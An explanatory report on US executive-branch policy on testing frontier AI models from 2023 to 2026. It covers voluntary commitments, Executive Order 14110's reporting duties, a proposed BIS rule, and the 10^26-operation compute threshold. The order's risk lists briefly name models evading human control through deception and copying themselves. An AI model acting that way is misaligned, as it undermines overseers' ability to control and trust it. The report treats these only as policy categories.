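# US executive-branch policy on frontier model testing, 2023 to 2026

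## What can a president require of AI developers without a new law?

Congress passed no statute specifically for frontier model testing between 2023 and 2026, so Joe Biden and Donald Trump relied on powers it had granted for other purposes, such as defence production, export control and federal purchasing. They could only ask developers to do what those powers didn't let them require. Both administrations used orders, memoranda, purchasing rules, agreements and pledges to try to learn what the most capable AI models can do, ideally before their public release. Biden's administration began this effort in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's central order in January 2025, and his administration then developed its own measures.

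A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In July 2023 the White House used GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan to define the frontier, but none of them would count as a frontier model today.

A red-team test is a structured attempt to find flaws or dangerous capabilities in a model, often by acting as an attacker would. A tester might use prompts to try to bypass the model's safeguards, or measure how much it can help someone break into a computer network. The definition in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden's main order on AI, also covers discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour.

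In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. Testing by the developer's own red team does not count, however thorough, because the company chooses what to look for and what to publish.

### The instruments and whom they bind

An executive order is a published presidential directive to federal agencies, and it binds private firms, including AI developers, only through powers that a statute gives. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the research service that advises Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In a concurring opinion whose framework judges still use, Justice Robert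 Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

Most of what an executive order contains doesn't apply directly to companies. Another Congressional Research Service guide, titled *Executive Orders*, reproduces an official description that says orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". Biden's order, for example, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to write guidelines that would enable developers to run red-team tests, but developers did not have to follow them. Biden also required companies to report information to the government, and for that he needed a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The order did not cover the whole government either, because its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies.

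A company challenging such a measure would usually sue the department that enforces it. As Richards notes, the Supreme Court has held that judges cannot directly review a president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must act. They can, however, set aside an agency's actions to carry out an order.

A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to the departments that deal with defence, intelligence and related matters. Richards finds no clear difference in substance between executive orders and other presidential directives, though the title can determine whether the government publishes the text in the Federal Register, its official gazette. The memorandum binds officials and affects developers indirectly, when an agency proposes a test or writes new terms into a contract.

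The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues its own memoranda instructing agencies how to use and buy technology. These also bind only agencies, and a developer with no federal customers can ignore them. But they put more pressure on companies that sell to the government, because an agency can refuse to buy from a company that will not meet the terms.

An agency rule can bind companies directly and carry penalties, but only if a statute gives the agency power over the subject. Making a rule takes time because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and the rule must then survive any lawsuits.

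A dispute over vocabulary in late 2026 showed the difference between ordering federal agencies to do something and requiring it of companies. Trump had ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and several offices renamed themselves within weeks. The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Trump then announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably take a rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and the commission could face a First Amendment suit for compelling speech. By the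 same reasoning, a president could not make AI developers hand over a model simply by ordering it.

The government cannot make developers sign research agreements, and an agreement binds those that do sign to the terms they accepted. When the Commerce Department redefined its testing body in June 2025, it listed "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators among the body's tasks, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy. One agreement, with the data and evaluation company Scale AI, dates from February 2025, and the first benchmark under it came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous ends, on which Scale had evaluated roughly 30 frontier models.

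A signed pledge is a company's public promise and creates no legal duty to test. A company that advertised its pledge while breaking it might conceivably face a claim for deceiving consumers, but that claim would concern the false advertising and would not result in the missing test being run.

### The agencies

The same few agencies turn up in nearly every measure.

- The Department of Commerce houses both the export-control office and the standards institute, and much of the testing policy runs through it.
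- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), inside Commerce, administers export controls. It can send a company an is-informed letter, a non-public notice that the company needs an export licence for a named item or activity.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also inside Commerce, writes standards and guidance and does not regulate.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks, which gives it a stock of knowledge about hacking that no civilian tester has.
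- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian networks and critical infrastructure. In June 2026 Trump gave it, the NSA and the Treasury the job of building a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* sets out.
- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. In 2023 Biden told it to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI models, among others.

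The testing body inside NIST has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The date comes from *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post by the advocacy group ARI. Since autumn 2026, the body has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

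The center's stated role changed little when it was renamed. Slides from NIST (2025) present CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the same description but replaces "AI" with "SI". The center is also small. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

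### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration asked AI developers for voluntary commitments before it ordered them to do anything. On 21 July 2023, it announced that seven developers had accepted a list of eight commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the developers as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

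In the first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, with help from independent experts. They would pay significant attention to whether a model lowers the barrier to making biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, what it can do once connected to tools or physical systems, and whether it can copy itself. The list also included bias and other societal risks. In a later commitment in the document, the companies promised to publish reports on the safety evaluations they had run for each significant new release, leaving out details too dangerous to disclose responsibly.

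Most of the companies already ran red-team exercises in-house. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the new element was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

The companies committed only to a testing regime "for" major releases. The White House summary, reproduced by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes testing "before their release", and the preamble to the commitments has similar language. But the commitment itself sets no deadline or minimum level of access, gives no government body a right to test, and attaches no consequence to a bad result. A developer could comply while choosing its own outside experts and releasing the model regardless of what they found.

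The July 2023 promises about particular models were also limited in scope, applying only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They did not cover GPT-4, and a company one step behind the leaders could keep releasing models without ever triggering them.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), that month's version, changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model. For a company behind the leaders, this covers more models, since each new best model of its own now counts. The September version also loosened the testing promise by having signatories attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use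 case".

The companies' 2023 commitments had no enforcement mechanism. The Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), reported the same day that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran the process, called the deal "a bridge to where we need to go", and the White House text describes the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations that would need new laws and enforcement. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but no one specified whose regulations would count or who would decide that they had taken effect.

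Tim Fist, a fellow in technology and national security at CNAS, thought developers should probably face limits on distributing a model widely if people could use it to threaten national security. None of the eight commitments imposed such a limit.

### Five tests of bindingness

The July 2023 commitments were clearly voluntary. Later measures are harder to classify. Some have "order" in the title but require nothing of companies. Others look like requests, but a company that declines can lose its federal sales. Five questions help to classify these measures.

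1. Whom does the measure address? An instruction to the Secretary of Commerce is not an instruction to OpenAI, even if OpenAI's models are its subject.
2. What statute stands behind it? A demand on a private firm needs one, and a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose may not stretch far enough.
3. What sanction follows a refusal? It may be a fine, a withheld licence or a lost sale, or there may be nothing beyond some bad publicity.
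4. Did anyone carry the measure out? For the most recent measures outsiders often cannot tell. The White House finalised a framework for testing models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it had still not published the text. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.
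5. How easily could someone withdraw it? A later president can generally undo an order with a signature, whereas undoing a rule normally takes another rulemaking. A company can drop a pledge by quietly ceasing to keep it.

The July 2023 commitments address developers directly, which most executive orders do not, but no statute or sanction backs them. A developer may still keep a pledge for years because customers and officials are watching. Even a legal duty may have little effect in practice, since it may lapse before anyone has enforced it.

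### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven developers make the voluntary commitments.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department announces AISI.
- February 2024: Commerce launches a consortium around AISI.
- 28 March 2024: OMB issues its memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI.
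- 29 August 2024: AISI announces research agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- September 2024: BIS proposes a reporting rule for developers.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 3 April 2025: OMB replaces its guidance on the use and purchase of AI.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI.
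- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: OMB issues a memorandum on what AI vendors must document.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and others agree to give the government access to models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".
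- June 2026: The government takes a released model offline through an export-control directive.
- 4 August 2026: Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House has finalised its testing framework.
- 29 September 2026: The White House unveils an industry accord and the "super intelligence" order, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.
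- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.
- 16 October 2026: NIST, the NSA and CISA publish ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office.

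## What did the 2023 executive order make developers report?

The main duty Executive Order 14110 placed on AI companies was to report to the federal government. In section 4.2(a), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring these reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a statute on industrial preparedness.

The reporting duty applied to companies developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one. The order used this term for a large general model that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. The definition in the White House text gives examples of such risks, including helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition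 even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capabilities. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to biological models above a lower figure.

### Training, weights and test results

Companies had to report any training of such a model, under way or planned. They also had to describe the physical and cyber measures protecting the training process from "sophisticated threats". An intruder who tampers with a model during training could plant a flaw that is hard to find later.

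Developers had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how the model responds to an input. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for instance when a developer stores its weights with a cloud provider. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can try to remove its safeguards.

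The last of the three reports covered the model's results in red-team tests, together with whatever the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as mitigations that improved those results. Biden tied this report to testing guidance that NIST had until late July 2024 to write. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects:

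- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it can replicate or propagate itself.

These subjects closely follow the voluntary list of July 2023 but omit chemical and radiological weapons, bias and other societal risks. They also omit deception of human overseers, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes it. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had tested whether its model could help with nerve agents therefore had no explicit duty to report the results.

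The order's definition of red-teaming also gave companies a lot of discretion. It noted that the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, but didn't specify how long it should last, how much access testers need, or whether they must be independent of the developer. A week of work by three employees could qualify, as could a six-month exercise by an outside laboratory.

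Section 4.2(a) also required companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" to report if they acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, meaning a set of linked machines powerful enough to train such models. They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they had no plans to train a model. The government could use both kinds of report to compare what developers said they were training with where the hardware was.

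### Reporting a test without having to run one

Section 4.2 required developers to report test results but did not require them to run tests. In the interim period, a company had to give the government the results of any relevant testing it "has conducted", so a company that had done no testing could comply by saying so. Biden also set no pass mark, and the section gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or block a release. If a company's own red team found that its model gave real help to someone trying to make bioweapons, the company had to report the finding and describe its mitigations, but could then release the model.

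The reporting requirement probably did little to discourage testing. Companies that tested more thoroughly had more to disclose, but the reports were confidential and companies had their own reasons to test.

The order did not require developers to run safety evaluations. Its general principles call for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use", but those principles guide federal agencies. Section 4.4 comes closest to compulsory testing. In it, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, which was to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of risky models, including requirements for safety evaluations.

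The administration's October 2023 fact sheet, which NCOIL, an association of state insurance legislators, reproduces in *Biden AI Exec Order* (2023), said that developers of the most powerful systems would have to "share their safety test results". That is accurate, but it could make the requirement seem stronger than it was, because a reader could reasonably assume that there would always be results to share.

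### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department met the deadline with a survey. On 26 January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the department was using the Defense Production Act to require companies to report every time they trained a new large language model. She said they would also have to share "the safety data" "so we can review it". She did not say what the government might do with the information, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

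The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, issued the survey the same day. BIS regularly surveys industries that matter to national defence, usually on topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research. This survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, and they had to answer.

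Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. It added that companies "now must share this information" and must also report large clusters, but it didn't say how the department had imposed the duty. The law firm Mayer Brown inferred in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that the statement referred to the BIS survey, and the dates are consistent with that.

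The same announcement mentioned a draft rule that would make American cloud companies tell the government when foreign customers used their machines to train the most powerful models. The proposal came from a different part of section 4.2 and rested on emergency economic powers instead of the DPA. It would not have given the government any information about American developers' tests.

Some people outside government who worried about advanced AI welcomed the survey. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told the Stanford Emerging Technology Review that it was reasonable for the government to know what AI companies were doing, given how much they were spending and what their chief executives were predicting. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called reporting an important step but said "much more is needed".

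By September 2024, the Commerce Department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments*, from October 2024, says that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed.

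The White House did not name the companies, say how many there were, or mention any decision made because of a report. Outsiders also can't tell which models the red-team results concerned, because the survey answers are confidential. BIS estimated in September 2024 that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so hardly any released model would have triggered the duty to report. The results may have come from models still in development, or companies may have reported on models below the threshold.

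### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a proposed rule that would have made reporting a regular duty, and it appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the law firm Covington's blog, explains that the rule would have amended BIS's existing regulations on industrial surveys. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the January survey as a "pilot", although the companies that received it had to answer.

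The proposal applied to any "covered U.S. person", a term that included American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It could therefore apply to universities and nonprofit laboratories as well as listed companies.

Such a person had to notify BIS of two kinds of "applicable activities": conducting an AI training run above the 10^26 threshold, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set capacity. For clusters, BIS proposed a faster minimum network speed than the order had used. Both triggers depended only on computing power, so a developer could not avoid the notification by arguing that its model was harmless. BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after its main run.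 It left models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey.

The company would first email BIS a short notification on one of four dates each year: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. The notification had to cover the next six months, so one due on 15 April would list activities planned up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company had 14 days from BIS's notice to resubmit them. It had seven days to answer any follow-up question, and could ask for an extension.

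A company with nothing more to report had to confirm each quarter that it had no applicable activities, and it could stop filing only after seven consecutive confirmations. This kept BIS in contact with a developer for nearly two years after its last large training run.

BIS's questions had to address the order's three topics: training and its security, the weights and their protection, and red-team results with the measures taken. BIS added a fourth topic, covering any other information about the safety and reliability of these models, and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The proposal's introduction lists this topic among those mandated by section 4.2(a)(i), but the order contains no such item. The fourth topic would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to a model's safety, including chemical weapons and deception, which the order's interim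 list had left out. Under the draft, the questions also "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

The proposed rule still gave BIS no power to make a company run a test. BIS said in its press release that the information would be vital for ensuring AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule set no standard for a model to meet. BIS said it wanted the reports in order to judge whether the defence industry could rely on these models, whether the government should invest in particular kinds, and whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. It did not say it would use them to approve releases.

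BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705 of the DPA. That section bars the government from disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS called the material "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The protection made it easier for companies to be candid, but the public would not have learned what the tests found or which companies had filed.

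BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which would cost far less than a training run at this scale.

### One training run under the proposed rule

Suppose BIS had finalized the rule as drafted and it had taken effect early in 2025. An American developer that has never filed before plans a run above the threshold, starting on 1 August 2025 and ending on 20 December, and intends to release the model on 1 February 2026. The dates when BIS sends its questions are invented, but the deadlines follow from the draft.

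| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company sends its first notification, because the run starts before 15 October. |
| 25 April 2025 | BIS sends its questions. |
| 25 May 2025 | The company's answers are due. |
| 15 July 2025 | The company notifies BIS again; the run is still planned. |
| 15 October 2025 | The company notifies BIS again; the run is under way. |
| 15 January 2026 | The company reports the run for the quarter in which it ended. |
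| 22 January 2026 | BIS asks for the red-team results on the finished model. |
| 1 February 2026 | The company releases the model. |
| 21 February 2026 | The company's answers are due. |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | The company sends seven quarterly confirmations, if it plans no other covered activity. |

The system gives BIS good early warning of training. BIS learns of the run three and a half months before it starts, and by late May it knows how the company plans to protect the training process and the weights. It has no test results yet because there is no model to test.

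The draft did not link any filing date to a release date, so the results could come too late to affect the release. In this example, the company can lawfully send them almost three weeks after the public starts using the model. BIS might see something earlier if it asked about unfinished versions after the October notification, and a cautious company might answer before the deadline.

Even the early warning depends on the company planning well ahead. If it decided on 20 April to begin a run on 1 June, its next notification would be due on 15 July, six weeks into the run. The draft is also slightly inconsistent about whether companies must report finished work. According to its introduction, companies report both what they did during the quarter and what they plan, but the proposed regulation would require them to identify activities planned for the next six months. The January filing in the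 table follows the introduction.

### Why the rule never took effect

BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report. Under the proposed rule, BIS would get its information from the companies themselves. IAPS, another think tank, used its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to call for a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could also report. An employee could then have reported a worrying test that they believed the company had left out of its answers.

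Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, just over three months after the comment period closed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not issued a final rule by then, and it never did. A public tracker's February 2026 copy of BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists no final rule. An entry under the same title (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also says the text has "not been enacted or otherwise finalized", though its summary is based on a copy from November 2024. There is no sign of a formal withdrawal notice either, so BIS seems to have taken no further action on the proposal.

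The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports, but the Commerce Department's general power to survey industry under the DPA came from a 2012 order. The department could therefore in principle have sent AI developers another survey after January 2025 without reviving Biden's order. No company ever had to make a quarterly filing, and BIS is known to have carried out only one compulsory collection under section 4.2(a), the survey of January 2024.

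## Why 10^26 operations, and which models did the threshold catch?

Biden's order used numerical thresholds in section 4.2(b), rather than its definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k), to determine who had to report. The best known threshold is 10^26 operations. The thresholds concern how much computing power a developer uses, while the definition concerns what a model is and what it can do, so a model could meet one without meeting the other.

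Under section 3(k), a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that:

- learns from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without human labels;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

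The White House text lists help with weapons, automated hacking and evasion of human control only as examples, so a model that posed another serious risk could also qualify. So could a model that becomes dangerous only after fine-tuning, if the fine-tuning is easy.

Nobody can be sure whether a model meets the last condition until it has been trained and tested. Biden also wanted reports on planned training, so he needed a trigger that companies could measure in advance. He told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions and update them regularly, and he set interim conditions to apply until the Secretary had defined them. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have changed some of the interim conditions, but it never took effect.

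| Condition | Biden's order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same number, but left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical top speed for training AI | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 a second, "without sparsity" |
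| Cluster's network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No such condition |

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower than the general one. A biological model with 5 billion parameters could pass it while being too small to meet the definition in section 3(k), and the order doesn't make clear whether its developer would have to report.

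The BIS changes narrow the cluster conditions in two ways and broaden them in one. The higher minimum network speed, which Mayer Brown also noted, would exclude clusters with slower links. The words "without sparsity" also narrow the conditions, because some chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, and their advertised top speeds may count the skipped work. But BIS dropped the requirement that the machines sit in one data centre, so it could have counted linked machines at several sites.

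That last change could matter for the largest training runs. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the OpenAI model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power to train it. Under Biden's conditions, a company could have spread a run across several sites without any of them counting as a reportable cluster, though the run would still have counted towards the 10^26 threshold.

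### How to count the operations

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The model threshold is a total over the whole of training, while the cluster threshold is a speed. For a large language model, a common approximation of the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

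Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38% of the threshold. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

The threshold can also be expressed in chips and time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate, 25,000 of these chips would need about 21 weeks to reach 10^26. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, this run would take about a year.

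A cluster at Biden's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second would take 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of full speed. A cluster a quarter as fast would take 116 days at 40%, which is still a practical length for a training run. A company could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. A cluster at the reporting threshold would pass the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes at full speed.

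### Why this number?

Biden's order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that none of the policies with compute thresholds had justified their numbers.

The most likely reason for choosing 10^26 operations is that it was safely above every existing model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The stricter duties in the European Union's AI Act start at 10^25, which is low enough to include GPT-4. Biden's threshold would instead catch the next generation of models. Hooker describes this as precautionary policy, because it rests on the belief that larger models will bring new risks.

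The threshold also limited the duty to wealthy companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. The true cost would have been higher, because their estimate leaves out staff and experiments and assumes a price for renting chips that they call "rather optimistic".

In September 2024, BIS said that the threshold exceeded virtually all models in use, citing a count that Epoch AI had published that April. Epoch had identified 81 models above 10^23 operations and another 86 that might be above it. Most were not biological models, but the count shows how common training on that scale had become.

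### Which models crossed it?

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that no company released a model above 10^26 operations while the reporting duty was in force, between January 2024 and January 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model above the threshold in Epoch's dataset. It came out in February 2025, about four weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order.

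| Model | Release | Epoch's estimate, in operations | Share of threshold | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 (announced) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | High precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High precision |
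| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% | Speculative |

Many of these figures are rough. When a developer has published too little about a model's training, Epoch AI often estimates the computation from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose computation it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would still leave GPT-4o below the threshold. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, so it is unlikely but possible that a model crossed the threshold while the duty was in force.

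The duty also covered training in progress, so the threshold probably caught Grok-3. On a cluster just large enough to be reportable under Biden's order, running at 40% of full speed, Grok-3 would have taken about 133 days to train. Even with twice the computing power, xAI must have started well before the revocation. It isn't public whether xAI told the Commerce Department about the run.

GPT-4.5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to apply the threshold. Epoch's table lists the model's training compute at 64% of the threshold. But Epoch AI's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative figure of about $200 million for the model's main training run, which would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. OpenAI knows whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the threshold, and a reporting duty would have let the government know too.

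Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models have crossed the threshold since. xAI's Grok-3 clearly did. Claude Opus 4 may have, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. In July 2026 Epoch listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, and there are no published estimates for the closed models of 2026.

Forecasts suggest that the number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gives about 10 and its aggressive scenario about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

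### The case for counting computation

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as an "initial filter", an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, because it has to plan and pay for the chips anyway. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Because large runs are expensive, the filter doesn't affect most startups and university researchers.

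Their case depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation tend to make fewer prediction errors. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect, and they call computation "a very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore think a computation threshold should trigger notification and further evaluation, but generally shouldn't decide which safeguards a company must adopt. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

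Biden mostly used the threshold to decide which companies had to report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude trigger does little harm in a reporting duty. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer only has to do some extra paperwork. That is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches too much, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which the government would not hear about.

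### The case against it

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments had set them by 2024, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But these effects already appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so neither the American nor the European threshold marks the point where they begin.

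She also argues that computation is a poor guide to capability, because better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. One of her examples is Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with over 22 times as many parameters. But computation also depends on the amount of training text, and Meta trained its model on far more. By the formula above, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon took nearly 4 × 10^24, or about five times as many. The example still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

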